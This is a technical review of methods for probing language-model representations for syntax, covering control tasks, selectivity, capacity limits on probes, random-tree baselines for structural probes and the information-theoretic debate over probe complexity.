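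The control score measures how well a probe can memorize random tags, not how much it memorizes when it has a real pattern to learn. The linear probe gets 71.2 percent of random tags right, and it can only do that by memorizing them. On real tags it can rely on whatever the vectors make easy to find, so 71 of its 97 points there need not come from memory. Similarly, a negative selectivity only means that the random task was easier.

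Hewitt and Liang also looked at the errors of ten linear probes and ten MLPs on real tags. The MLPs were better at the subtle distinction between adjectives and nouns in phrases such as *rental equipment*. But they tagged singular names ending in *-s* as plural much more often than the linear probes did, for example *Dataproducts* or *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.* Hewitt and Liang suggest that an MLP can detect signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and then combine them. If so, the MLP itself constructs part of its answer, though the evidence is a manual inspection of errors, which doesn't test that mechanism.

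### Limiting the probe

If probes memorize because they have too much capacity, limiting them should lower the control score more than the linguistic score. Hewitt and Liang tried several limits:

| Limit | Default | Values tried | Effect on selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank or hidden size | 1,000 | 2, 4, 10, 45 (tags); 5, 10, 50, 100 (heads) | Rises at little cost in accuracy, at the right size |
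| Weight decay | 0 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 | Can rise a lot, especially for heads, at the right setting |
| Training sentences | 39,832 | 4,000 and 400 | Rises for tags, but head accuracy falls sharply |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 50,000 down to 1,500 | Hardly changes for tags, rises for MLPs on heads |
| Dropout | 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | Rises for the bilinear probe, no consistent gain for MLPs |

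Weight decay penalizes large weights. Dropout sets a random share of the inputs or hidden values to zero at each training step.

Hewitt and Liang cap the rank of a linear or bilinear probe at $\ell$ by writing its matrix as a product $A = LR$, where $R$ reduces a vector to $\ell$ numbers and $L$ uses only those numbers. This is the same kind of bottleneck as a structural probe with $k$ rows. For an MLP, they shrink the hidden layer instead. The linear tag probe has 45 outputs, so its rank can't exceed 45, and only the caps of 2, 4 and 10 restrict it.

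The curves of accuracy and selectivity against rank show that MLPs with 10 hidden units for tags, or 50 for heads, become more selective while their accuracy stays high. Hewitt and Liang conclude that hidden layers with hundreds of units are larger than these tasks need. They then picked one setting for each probe by hand, aiming for high accuracy and high selectivity together. The table below lists these settings, plus the bilinear probe with dropout:

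| Task, probe and limit | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Default selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 26.0 |
| Tags, MLP-1, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 4.5 |
| Tags, MLP-2, 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Heads, bilinear, weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| Heads, bilinear, dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 | 6.6 |
| Heads, MLP-1, weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 | −0.7 |
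| Heads, MLP-2, 50 units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, MLP-1's accuracy falls by 0.1 points on real tags and 12.2 on random ones, so its selectivity rises from 4.5 to 16.6. Real tags probably need fewer units because they match how the vectors are arranged. Nouns tend to lie near other nouns, so a few well-chosen directions can separate them from verbs. Hernandez and Andreas needed only 5 dimensions for the real tags in this layer of ELMo. In the control task, *dog* and *cat* may have different tags while *dog* shares one with *of*. The probe has to separate nearby words and group distant ones, for thousands of words, which is hard to do with only ten hidden units.

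The number of parameters doesn't explain how well a probe fits random tags. An MLP-1 with 10 hidden units has about 10,700 parameters, less than a quarter of the roughly 46,100 in the full linear probe, yet it gets 80.6 percent of random tags right, compared with 71.2 for the linear probe. An MLP can assign the same tag to several separate regions of the space, which suits random tags much better than the single convex region per tag that a linear probe allows. Comparing capacities by rank or parameter count is therefore safer within one kind of probe than between kinds.

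A smaller hidden layer improves selectivity much less with heads than with tags. At 50 units, MLP-2 loses 1.1 points on real heads and only 2.2 on random ones. (The 50-unit setting comes from the caption of the results table, but the text says both MLPs for heads use weight decay, so this comparison is less certain than the one for tags.) Two differences between the tasks probably explain this. The control task for heads has three behaviours instead of 45 tags, so a probe needs to store less about each word, and a few dimensions may be enough. Real heads also need more dimensions than real tags (13 compared with 5 for this layer, by Hernandez and Andreas's count). A small hidden layer therefore starts to lower accuracy on the linguistic task before it limits memorization much.

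A drop in the control score doesn't always mean the probe has become worse at memorizing. With 400 training sentences instead of 39,832, far fewer of the test words appear in training, so the highest possible control score also falls. Selectivity would rise even if the probe memorized every word it saw. Hewitt and Liang expect an improvement because general rules take fewer examples to learn than a list of words. That may well be true, but we would need the control score on words seen in training to separate the two effects.

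Dropout was the most popular way to regularize a probe, but at a rate of 0.4 it made the tagging MLPs slightly less selective. MLP-2's accuracy rose by 0.1 points on real tags and by 0.9 on random ones. Dropout may mainly keep a probe from fitting the details of particular training sentences. That would help in both tasks, since the control task also tests familiar words in new sentences. Regularization is usually meant to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, which is a different goal from reducing memorization of words.

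Dropout worked very well for the bilinear probe, raising accuracy from 89.0 to 90.4 and more than doubling selectivity, to 16.7. The bilinear probe with weight decay is 0.6 points more accurate than the dropout version, but its selectivity is less than half as high, at 7.9. This contradicts Hewitt and Liang's statement that their hand-picked settings are considerably more selective than dropout in all cases. Their advice to prefer linear and bilinear probes still holds for selectivity but not for accuracy on heads, where even the restricted MLP-2 is almost 2 points more accurate than the best bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that a bilinear function cannot extract some of the syntax in ELMo.

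### Comparing layers

Earlier studies had found that probes tag more accurately from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 2, and it was natural to infer that layer 1 represents parts of speech better. But layer 1 is also closer to the input, so the probe may simply have an easier time recognizing the word. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers with an untrained BiLSTM, as in the structural probe experiments. Each cell gives accuracy, with selectivity in brackets:

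| Vectors | Tags, linear | Tags, MLP-1 | Heads, bilinear | Heads, MLP-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BiLSTM | 96.3 (20.6) | 97.1 (1.6) | 79.9 (−4.3) | 86.5 (−9.0) |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 (26.0) | 97.3 (4.5) | 89.7 (6.7) | 92.5 (−1.0) |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 (31.4) | 97.0 (8.8) | 84.5 (6.2) | 89.5 (1.4) |

(The figures for heads in layer 1 differ slightly from those in the paper's first results table.)

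Hewitt and Liang conclude that part-of-speech probes on layer 2 must be using something the model learned, even though the MLP is about as accurate on layer 2 (97.0 percent) as on the untrained network (97.1 percent). The linear probe gets 75.7 percent of the control task's random tags right from the untrained network, 71.2 percent from layer 1 and 65.2 percent from layer 2. We calculated these control scores by subtracting selectivity from accuracy. They show that word identity is harder to read from layer 2 than from the untrained network, although the real tags are no harder to read.

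That is a good argument against dismissing layer 2. A vector that has lost some of the difference between *dog* and *cat* but still marks both as nouns has moved from representing the word towards representing the category, and raw accuracy doesn't measure this change. The argument for preferring layer 2 over layer 1 is weaker, because layer 1's 0.6-point lead may come from easier access to word identity or from better tags. The Stanford NLP Group essay says only that the result reopens the question.

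For heads, the choice of layer is less ambiguous. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe is 5.2 points more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 and slightly more selective (6.7 compared with 6.2), although they write that probes on layer 2 are more selective for both tasks and all probes. Layer 1 also outperforms the untrained network by 9.8 points in accuracy and 11 in selectivity, so easier memorization can't explain why the trained model does better.

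### Later uses

Control tasks remain in use with newer models and other languages. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a tagging control task for six languages and used a 50-unit MLP to probe seven multilingual models. For isiXhosa, selectivity at the best layer was 38.2 for XLM-R-large and 43.1 for Nguni-XLMR-large, a version of XLM-R-large adapted to isiXhosa and three related languages. Both models were tested on the same words and random tags, so the difference is informative about the models.

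Differences between languages are harder to interpret. Selectivity ranged from 30.9 to 43.1 for isiXhosa but only from −0.8 to 7.6 for Igbo. Aduah and Meyer attribute Igbo's low scores to the small amount of text from its language family in the models' training data. The ceiling on control-task scores may also contribute to the gap. IsiXhosa combines many grammatical markers in a single word, so its test sentences probably contain more word forms that never occurred in the probe's training data. The probe can't memorize control labels for those words, which lowers its control score and raises selectivity for a reason unrelated to the model. Reporting the share of unseen words for each language would show how large this effect is.

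Wang and colleagues used control tasks to study the language models Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B at 19 stages of training. Selectivity was negative at every stage for two syntactic properties, a word's depth in the tree and the length of the link to its head. They explain that these properties depend mostly on context, whereas the random labels depend only on the word's identity, which is easy to read from the vectors. Selectivity still rose steadily for both properties during training. A negative value therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a property, and Wang and colleagues advise reading their results conservatively where selectivity is negative. Control scores changed very little during training, so for many properties the selectivity curve is nearly the accuracy curve shifted up or down.

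A control task should target whichever shortcut is available to the probe, so the random labels don't have to follow word types. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on the internal states of a model as it reasons step by step, where the shortcut is a state's position in the chain. One control gives every position a fixed random label. A second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which tests whether a probe can separate successes from failures at the same point in the chain.

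Some outputs don't divide into one answer per word. Aduah and Meyer used randomly re-initialized models instead of a control task for named entities, because a name can span several words and it was not obvious how to give such a span a random behaviour. A structural probe raises a similar difficulty, although its formula is closely related to the bilinear probe's:

$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 = \lVert Bh_i\rVert^2 + \lVert Bh_j\rVert^2 - 2\,h_j^\top B^\top B\,h_i .$$

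The last term is a bilinear score with $A = B^\top B$. The default bilinear probe gets 82.4 percent of random heads right, so a structural probe might also memorize a good deal. But a structural probe trains on the tree distances between all pairs of words. Attaching words to themselves or to the ends of the sentence rarely produces a tree from which to compute these distances, so the structural probe's control task needs random trees.

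## Testing whether a structural probe memorizes

Hewitt and Liang's random heads can't serve as a control for a structural probe, because the probe has to fit a distance for every pair of words and random heads can leave some pairs unconnected. In the earlier draw for *We took the morning flight*, *took* and *morning* attach only to themselves. No path connects them to each other or to the other words, so seven of the ten pairs have no tree distance.

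Limisiewicz and Mareček, who designed the orthogonal probe, replaced each sentence's parse with a random tree. They kept the vectors and the loss the same, so a probe that beats chance on these trees must be fitting noise.

### What each kind of random answer tests

Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns each word type a random answer to test whether a probe memorizes vocabulary. Each word type keeps its answer in new sentences, so they score the task on sentences outside the training data.

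Random trees drawn separately for each sentence follow no such rule. *Flight* may attach to *took* in one sentence and to *the* in the next. The probe can only fit accidental features of the training sentences, which don't help it predict the tree of a new sentence. The score on random trees is therefore meaningful only on the training data, where Limisiewicz and Mareček compute it. They score the real tasks on held-out test sentences.

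A test on random trees can therefore miss the shortcut that a structural probe seems most likely to take. The 2019 depth probe, for example, seems to have learned which words tend to be roots. A probe could rely on such tendencies and still fail completely on random trees.

A control that tests whether a probe memorizes vocabulary is possible for trees too. Each word type gets one fixed random number, and each word in a sentence attaches to the nearest earlier word with a higher number, or to the nearest later one if there is none. If the words in *We took the morning flight* have the numbers 3, 8, 5, 1 and 6, then *took* is the root, *We*, *the* and *flight* attach to it, and *morning* attaches to *the*. The result is always a tree if earlier copies of a repeated word count as higher than later ones. A probe that memorized the numbers could predict at least part of the tree for a new sentence.

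### Results on BERT-large

The table gives the highest correlation across BERT-large's 24 layers for each of four kinds of probe. The "six other tasks" are distance and depth in the parse tree, in WordNet's hierarchy of word meanings, and in word order. Overall selectivity is the average correlation on these six tasks minus the average on the two random tasks.

| | Scaling weights only | Ordinary probe | Orthogonal probe | Orthogonal, all tasks jointly |
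|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random distance | .149 | .242 | .220 | .208 |
| Random depth | .008 | .206 | .136 | .107 |
| Average of six other tasks | .463 | .896 | .891 | .883 |
| Overall selectivity | .385 | .673 | .713 | .726 |

The probes fit random trees poorly because the training set has too many distances to fit. The English Web Treebank has 12,543 training sentences of about 15 words each, or more than 1.3 million pairs of words within sentences. A square probe for BERT-large has only 524,800 free parameters, so it can't fit arbitrary distances for all those pairs. With only forty sentences, as shown earlier, the same probe might fit random trees perfectly. The low scores therefore show only that this probe can't memorize this many trees.

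Limisiewicz and Mareček conclude that the orthogonal probe is less vulnerable to memorization than the ordinary one. At least for depth, the difference is much larger than the variation between runs, with standard deviations of .010 for the ordinary probe and .007 for the orthogonal one. But the two probes can represent exactly the same distances, so a smaller capacity can't explain the orthogonal probe's lower score. Gradient descent must have found a map that fits the noise less well.

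Joint training has a smaller and less consistent effect. Training on all the tasks together raises selectivity from .713 to .726, but training on all the distances together and all the depths together lowers it to .699. The paper describes an increase from .673 to .726 under joint training, but most of that increase comes from switching from the ordinary probe to the orthogonal one, before any joint training.

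Overall selectivity is also a poor guide to syntax, because four of the six tasks have nothing to do with parse trees. Two of them even reward memorized vocabulary. A word's depth in WordNet depends only on its dictionary form and part of speech, so a probe could learn it word by word, much as it could learn a control task. For parse trees alone, subtraction gives these selectivities:

| Probe | Tree distance | Tree depth |
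|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .601 | .650 |
| Orthogonal | .622 | .722 |
| Orthogonal, all tasks jointly | .624 | .745 |

Each of these figures is a test score minus a training score, whereas Hewitt and Liang compare two scores on the same unseen sentences. The gap between training and test scores on the real parses would measure overfitting more directly.

The random-tree scores do help compare layers. Limisiewicz and Mareček found that these scores stay steady across all 24 layers, while the scores for real parses peak in the middle and upper layers. The peak therefore can't come from some layers being easier to fit to random trees.

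### Why random distances correlate above zero

The correlation for random distances never falls much below .15, even for a probe that trains only the 1,024 scaling weights. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that the probes learn basic properties of trees. For example, if two words are each one edge from a third, they must be two edges from each other. This property can help a probe that has already fitted some of a tree's edges, but it doesn't reveal which words are close together in a random tree.

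The way the correlation is calculated may be a simpler explanation. For each word, the metric compares a row of true distances with a row of predicted ones. If the rows include the word's distance to itself, they agree on at least one entry, because that distance is zero in both and always ranks lowest. Suppose the other $n-1$ distances are in random order. For ranks without ties, the Spearman correlation is

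$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} ,$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. The self-distance contributes nothing to the sum, and the rest contribute $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ on average. The expected correlation is therefore

$$1-\frac{n-2}{n+1}=\frac{3}{n+1} .$$

That is .5 for a five-word sentence and .06 for a 50-word sentence. The average over lengths from 5 to 50 is .146.

The reported scores fit this explanation remarkably well. Depth has no self-distance, so its floor should be zero:

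| Probe that can hardly memorize, or can't use what it memorized | Random distance | Random depth |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the calculation | .146 | 0 |
| Scaling weights only | .149 | .008 |
| Strongest sparsity penalty | .155 | .010 |
| Held-out sentences | .151 | −.002 |

The held-out scores come from an earlier version of the paper, which used slightly different settings. They also suggest that the random trees are unrelated to word order. Probes can recover a word's position from BERT almost perfectly, so if earlier words tended to be nearer the root, a probe could have predicted some of the random depths in new sentences.

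If this explanation is right, fitting noise adds only about .07 to the orthogonal probe's random distance score and .10 to the ordinary probe's. The self-distances also raise the scores on real parses, but by less, because a correlation that is already high has less room to rise. Subtracting the random score from the real one therefore understates selectivity for distance by about 15 percent. Without the self-distances, the orthogonal probe's selectivity for tree distance would be about .73 rather than .62, almost the same as for depth.

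### Selectivity as the dimensions fall

If low rank protects against memorizing, selectivity should rise as the probe loses dimensions. Limisiewicz and Mareček don't report selectivity at each size, but we can calculate it from their experiments with a sparsity penalty, which pushes scaling weights to zero. The number of dimensions left is in brackets:

| Penalty | Tree distance | Random distance | Selectivity | Tree depth | Random depth | Selectivity |
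|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .842 (189) | .222 (399) | .620 | .858 (137) | .128 (259) | .730 |
| 0.005 | .835 (76) | .208 (116) | .627 | .856 (26) | .037 (6) | .819 |
| 0.05 | .784 (21) | .163 (20) | .621 | .832 (2) | .011 (1) | .821 |
| 0.1 | .746 (14) | .155 (13) | .591 | .822 (1) | .010 (1) | .812 |

For distance, selectivity stays near .62 from 189 dimensions down to 21, then falls to .59 at 14. The penalty removes most of the little memorizing there was, since the score on random distances ends up close to its floor of about .15. But the score on real trees falls by at least as much. For depth, selectivity rises from .73 to .82 with the first penalty and then hardly changes.

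Each row compares probes with the same penalty, not the same rank. Without a penalty, the random-distance probe uses 399 dimensions and the tree-distance probe uses 189. If the random-distance score rises with the number of dimensions, a random-distance probe with 189 dimensions would score between .208 and .222, so selectivity at that rank would be between .620 and .634. At 76 dimensions, selectivity would be between .627 and .672, so it could have a modest peak there.

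The mismatch matters more for depth. With the smallest penalty, the probe keeps 26 dimensions for real depths but 6 for random ones. At 26 dimensions, random depth could score anywhere from .037 to .128, so selectivity could be between .73 and .82. The rise in the table might therefore come partly or entirely from comparing probes of different sizes.

These results give only weak support to the claim that low rank protects against memorizing. A probe with few dimensions clearly fits noise less well. But for tree distance, a probe with 189 dimensions is more accurate than one with 21 and about as selective. The penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps, so the drop in the random scores may not be due to rank alone.

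Limisiewicz and Mareček argue that the random tasks use so many dimensions because memorizing requires a large capacity. Random distance may have another explanation. When the vectors contain no information about a tree, the best a probe can do is predict the same typical distance for every pair of words. Placing $n$ words at equal distances from one another takes $n-1$ dimensions, and more dimensions help even out the distances when the same map is used for every sentence. The probe may therefore keep hundreds of dimensions to make a good constant guess, which would explain why cutting them from 399 to 116 lowers the correlation by only .014.

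The dimensions for random trees overlap more with those for distance in the sentence than with those for syntax. In the probe trained on all tasks at layer 16, distance in random trees uses 262 dimensions. It shares 30 of them with distance in syntax trees, where we would expect about 32 by chance, and 50 with distance in the sentence, where we would expect 18. A word's position distinguishes it from the other words in any sentence, which may make position useful both for memorizing and for spacing words evenly.

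### Memorizing at a given rank

No published study appears to measure a structural probe's selectivity at each maximum rank. Measuring this would require training one probe on real parses and another on random trees at each maximum rank.

The nearest equivalent comes from Hernandez and Andreas, who looked for the smallest sufficient subspace for Hewitt and Liang's control tasks as well as the real ones. The table gives the accuracy for heads in BERT-base, with the smallest sufficient number of dimensions in brackets:

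| Layer | Real heads | Random behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% (13) | 80% (7) |
| 1 | 71% (17) | 80% (9) |
| 4 | 77% (13) | 79% (10) |
| 8 | 81% (13) | 71% (12) |
| 12 | 76% (20) | 65% (11) |

At every layer, the random behaviours need fewer dimensions than the real heads. A cap on rank that is loose enough for real heads would therefore do little to prevent this kind of memorizing. In ELMo, by contrast, the random behaviours need more dimensions than the real heads, but at most four more.

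Tags give the opposite result. Real part-of-speech tags need between 4 and 10 dimensions in BERT, while random tags need 26 in layer 0 and 128 or 256 in the other layers. Hernandez and Andreas suggest that the control for heads is too easy, because it has only three behaviours and a non-linear network can separate them. Linear probes scored lower on that control. A structural probe is also linear, so memorizing at low rank may be harder for it than we would expect from these numbers. But whether a low rank prevents memorizing clearly depends on what the probe has to memorize.

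### Checks with untrained models

Diego-Simón and colleagues also trained their Polar Probe on a randomly initialized model. They used AUC to measure how well the direction between two linked words distinguishes the types of link. AUC here is the probability that two links of the same type point in more similar directions than two links of different types, and chance is 50 percent.

| Vectors and probe | AUC |
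|---|---|
| Trained model, Polar Probe | 95% |
| Trained model, no probe | 80% |
| Trained model, structural probe | 74% |
| Randomly initialized model, Polar Probe | 50% |

Diego-Simón and colleagues conclude that the probe can't learn to cluster link types without a rich underlying space. The 50 percent score does show that the probe can't sort links from arbitrary vectors, but it is surprisingly low. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged 96.3 percent of words correctly from an untrained BiLSTM, and the parts of speech of two linked words reveal a lot about the link between them. A probe that could recover the words from the random model's vectors should have beaten chance. Either sixteen random layers made the words hard to recover or the probe's training failed. In both cases, the test provides little evidence about whether the probe memorizes vocabulary.

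The 80 percent for raw vectors is better evidence, because memorizing can't explain a score obtained without training on parses. That score accounts for 30 of the Polar Probe's 45 points above chance. These figures cover only link types, so we can't use them to judge how much a probe memorizes about tree distances.

A control task score depends on the model's vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and ran this control on both a trained model and a randomly initialized one. Control accuracy was substantially lower on the random model for all three probing methods in the paper. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, by contrast, a linear probe learned random tags more easily from an untrained BiLSTM than from ELMo. Random trees might therefore be easier to fit in one model than another, even with the same probe and treebank.

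### Random labels for pairs of words

Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, adapted the control task to constituency trees, which group words into nested phrases such as noun phrases and verb phrases. In one task, a linear probe receives the vectors of two words and predicts which of 28 labels applies to the smallest phrase containing both. The control assigns each pair of word types a random label that stays the same in every sentence.

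They also probed for chunks, where the task is to say whether a word begins, continues or ends a phrase, or forms one alone. A detailed version adds the type of phrase. The chunking controls give each word type a random label in the usual way. For RoBERTa, the accuracies in percent are as follows (the control and untrained scores come from subtraction):

| Task | Accuracy | Control | Selectivity | Untrained BERT | Gain over untrained |
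|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest shared phrase | 84.4 | 24.5 | 59.9 | 57.9 | 26.5 |
| Chunks, simple | 95.9 | 79.0 | 16.9 | 68.6 | 27.3 |
| Chunks, detailed | 90.7 | 76.5 | 14.2 | 52.0 | 38.7 |

The result for shared phrases has by far the highest selectivity of the three, but the smallest gain over an untrained network. Arps and colleagues acknowledge that the control for pairs is much harder than the others, because there are many more pairs of words than words. Many test pairs will not be among the 100,000 training pairs, which limits how high the control score can be.

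A linear probe would do poorly even on pairs from its training data, because it adds one score for the first word to another for the second. Suppose *the dog* and *a cat* have label 1, while *the cat* and *a dog* have label 2. Both sets contain the same four words in the same positions, so their scores add up to the same total, and no choice of word scores can get all four labels right. A selectivity of 59.9 therefore reflects this limit more than any property of RoBERTa.

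A simpler baseline, which gives the probe only one of the two words, is more informative. The probe identifies the shared phrase correctly 66.5 percent of the time from the left word alone and 40.8 percent from the right word alone. Using both words raises accuracy by about 18 points over the left word alone.

Arps and colleagues also rebuilt whole constituency trees by combining three linear classifiers. They used an untrained network instead of a control task as the baseline for these trees. The trees from RoBERTa had an F1 of 82.6, compared with 51.4 for a BERT with random transformer weights but its original word embeddings.

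They then replaced two thirds of the words in the treebank with others from similar grammatical contexts, which produced nonsense such as *a Dutch snaking group*. When they trained and tested on these sentences, F1 fell to 72.8 for RoBERTa and 44.7 for the random network. If the probe had mainly memorized which words occur together, RoBERTa should have lost most of its lead over the random network, but the lead shrank only from 31 points to 28. But the replacements have the same part of speech and the same kinds of links as the originals, so a probe that had memorized each word's usual grammatical role could still use that knowledge.

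## The dispute over limiting a probe's capacity

The checks described so far treat memorization as a fault in a probe, and a lower rank as one way to reduce it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) disagree in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, and recommend always using the most accurate probe available, however large it is.

### Why limit a probe?

A small probe is less able to learn the task by itself. When Hewitt and Liang made their tagging networks smaller, for example, accuracy fell far more on random tags than on real ones.

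Limiting a probe's capacity also makes a good score more informative. If a single linear map recovers the trees of all sentences, the vectors encode those trees in a form that later computations could easily use, whereas a deep network's success shows only that the information is somewhere in the vectors.

A limited probe may miss syntax that the model encodes in a more complicated way. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) repeat Saphra and Lopez's warning that most models aren't trained to make the information in their vectors linearly separable. So a linear probe's failure to find a property is weak evidence that the vectors lack it.

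### Probing as a measurement of information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues define probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a linguistic property $T$ and a vector $R$, it is

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the entropy of the property, the average number of bits it takes to state its value. $H(T\mid R)$ is the average number of bits it takes for someone who already knows the vector. Calculating $H(T\mid R)$ exactly would require the true probability $p$ of every answer given every vector. A probe supplies estimated probabilities $q$ instead, and its expected loss on new data is

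$$H_q(T\mid R)=H(T\mid R)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The last term, the KL divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so $H(T)$ minus the probe's loss can't exceed the true mutual information. A better probe gives a higher and therefore closer estimate.

For English dependency labels, such as subject or object, the entropy $H(T)$ is 4.48 bits. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues trained 50 deep networks on vectors from multilingual BERT, and the best had a loss of 0.45 bits. The vectors therefore carry at least about 4.03 bits of information about the label. If a cap on rank had raised the loss to 1 bit, the estimate would have fallen to 3.48 bits, even though the vectors had not changed.

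Hewitt and Liang ask whether a high score means that the vectors encode syntax or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe measures the information in the vectors by learning the task.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by rearranging the same formula:

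$$H_q(T\mid R)=H(T)-I(T;R)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

They argue that a low loss can come from informative vectors or from a probe that has learned the task well. But the KL term can't be negative, so even a perfect probe has a high loss on uninformative vectors. Their worry does apply to comparisons between models. If a probe has a lower loss on one model's vectors than on another's, the first model's vectors may contain more information, or the probe may have come closer to the true probabilities.

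### Vectors that preserve the sentence preserve its tree

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also prove an uncomfortable corollary of their definition. Let $S$ be a sentence and $f(S)$ the vectors a model computes from it. The data-processing inequality states that computing on data can't add information about anything else. If the model gives every sentence different vectors, some function $f^{-1}$ recovers the sentence from them, and we can apply the inequality twice:

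$$I(T;S)\;\ge\; I(T;f(S))\;\ge\; I\bigl(T;f^{-1}(f(S))\bigr)=I(T;S).$$

The first and last quantities are the same, so all three are equal. The vectors carry exactly as much information about the tree as the sentence does. The paper calls searching for syntax in them "nonsensical" because we know the answer in advance.

The proof assumes that no two sentences produce the same vectors. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues call this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. That makes duplicates unlikely but doesn't rule them out, since a network could map every sentence to zero. The assumption also fails for ELMo's layer 0, where repeated occurrences of *the* in a sentence have the same vector.

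Later work supports the assumption for transformers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that decoder-only language models map different prompts to different hidden states. It also cites a proof that transformers with random weights almost surely do the same. By this measure, an untrained transformer encodes the tree as completely as a trained one, yet the structural probe recovers trees much better from the trained one.

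Rank is equally irrelevant to mutual information. Suppose we project all the vectors onto one randomly chosen direction. Two different vectors land on the same number only if their difference is exactly perpendicular to that direction, which has probability zero. The probability that this happens to any pair in a countable set of vectors is also zero. With unlimited numerical precision, a rank-1 probe therefore keeps all the information about the tree, so we can't use mutual information to determine how many dimensions syntax occupies.

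In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the proof but reject mutual information as the goal of probing. An encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the readable version does, because unlimited computation could break the code. By this measure, a model that gave every sentence its own arbitrary number would be as informative as BERT. BERT is more useful because it has already made properties of the sentence accessible.

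Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues largely concede this, acknowledging that BERT may make syntax easier to extract. They recommend that future work properly define ease of extraction, but they don't attempt a definition themselves.

### Control functions

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues still need a baseline, because much of the information about a word's grammar comes from the word itself. A control task keeps the vectors and randomizes the answers. Their alternative, a control function, keeps the real answers and removes context from the vectors. It identifies the word type behind a contextual vector and replaces the vector with a fixed one for that type. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

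$$\mathcal G(T,R,c)=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))=H(T\mid c(R))-H(T\mid R).$$

They used this to test how much multilingual BERT adds to fastText, a set of context-free word vectors learned from text. The table shows dependency labels for four of their eleven languages, in bits:

| Language | Entropy of the labels | Left with fastText | Left with BERT | Gain (share of entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
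| Korean | 4.17 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Finnish | 4.42 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

English has the largest relative gain of the eleven languages. For part-of-speech tags, the gain is positive in only five. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues conclude that BERT doesn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

The percentages understate the English result. FastText already removes 3.48 of the 4.48 bits of entropy, so other vectors could remove at most 1 bit more, and BERT removes more than half of that remaining bit. But the task gives the probe each word together with its head, so it doesn't test whether BERT encodes which words are linked in the tree.

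The estimated gain for tags was −0.13 bits in Turkish, although the true gain can't be negative if the word can be recovered from BERT's vector. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues explain that the probes couldn't learn the necessary functions well enough from a finite training set. Even their best probes therefore partly measured how easy those functions were to learn. With perfect probes, the gain would equal $I(T;S\mid W)$, the information about the tag $T$ that the sentence $S$ adds to the word type $W$, which is a property of the language and not of BERT.

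### Is memorizing a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues' second objection to control tasks is that learning a language includes memorizing words, so they see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorizing. They also consider these random tasks unlike real language, because a control task gives a word like *love* the same tag everywhere, even though it can be a noun or a verb.

Memorizing is part of knowing a language, but a probe should measure only what the model has memorized. If ELMo has learned from text that *flight* is a noun, the probe's score should reflect that, but if the probe learned it from the treebank, the score overstates what ELMo has learned. Mutual information can't separate these cases, because it depends only on whether the vector determines the answer.

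A better objection is that a control score may not depend only on the probe. Hewitt and Liang attribute success on the control task to the probe alone because the task's answers are random. If they were right, a probe should do about as well on this task with any vectors that distinguish the words.

*Probing via Prompting* tested this by comparing GPT-2 with an untrained copy. It used logistic regression, an MLP and a method based on prompting. In the prompting method, GPT-2 reads the sentence and the word in question, preceded by 200 trained vectors, and predicts the tag as its next token. All figures are percentages of correct tags:

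| Method | Real tags, trained | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, trained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 35.8 |

All three methods learned random tags less well from the untrained model than from the trained one, so the control score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. The two checks also give conflicting results for prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, which suggests that it memorizes the most. But on the untrained model it is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself.

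This can happen because prompting works through GPT-2's own layers, which can help the prefix look up a word's random tag when the network is trained but not when it is random. Each method had only one pass through the training data, so longer training might narrow the gap for the two external probes. Control tasks can still be used to compare external probes on the same vectors, but these results make comparisons between models unreliable.

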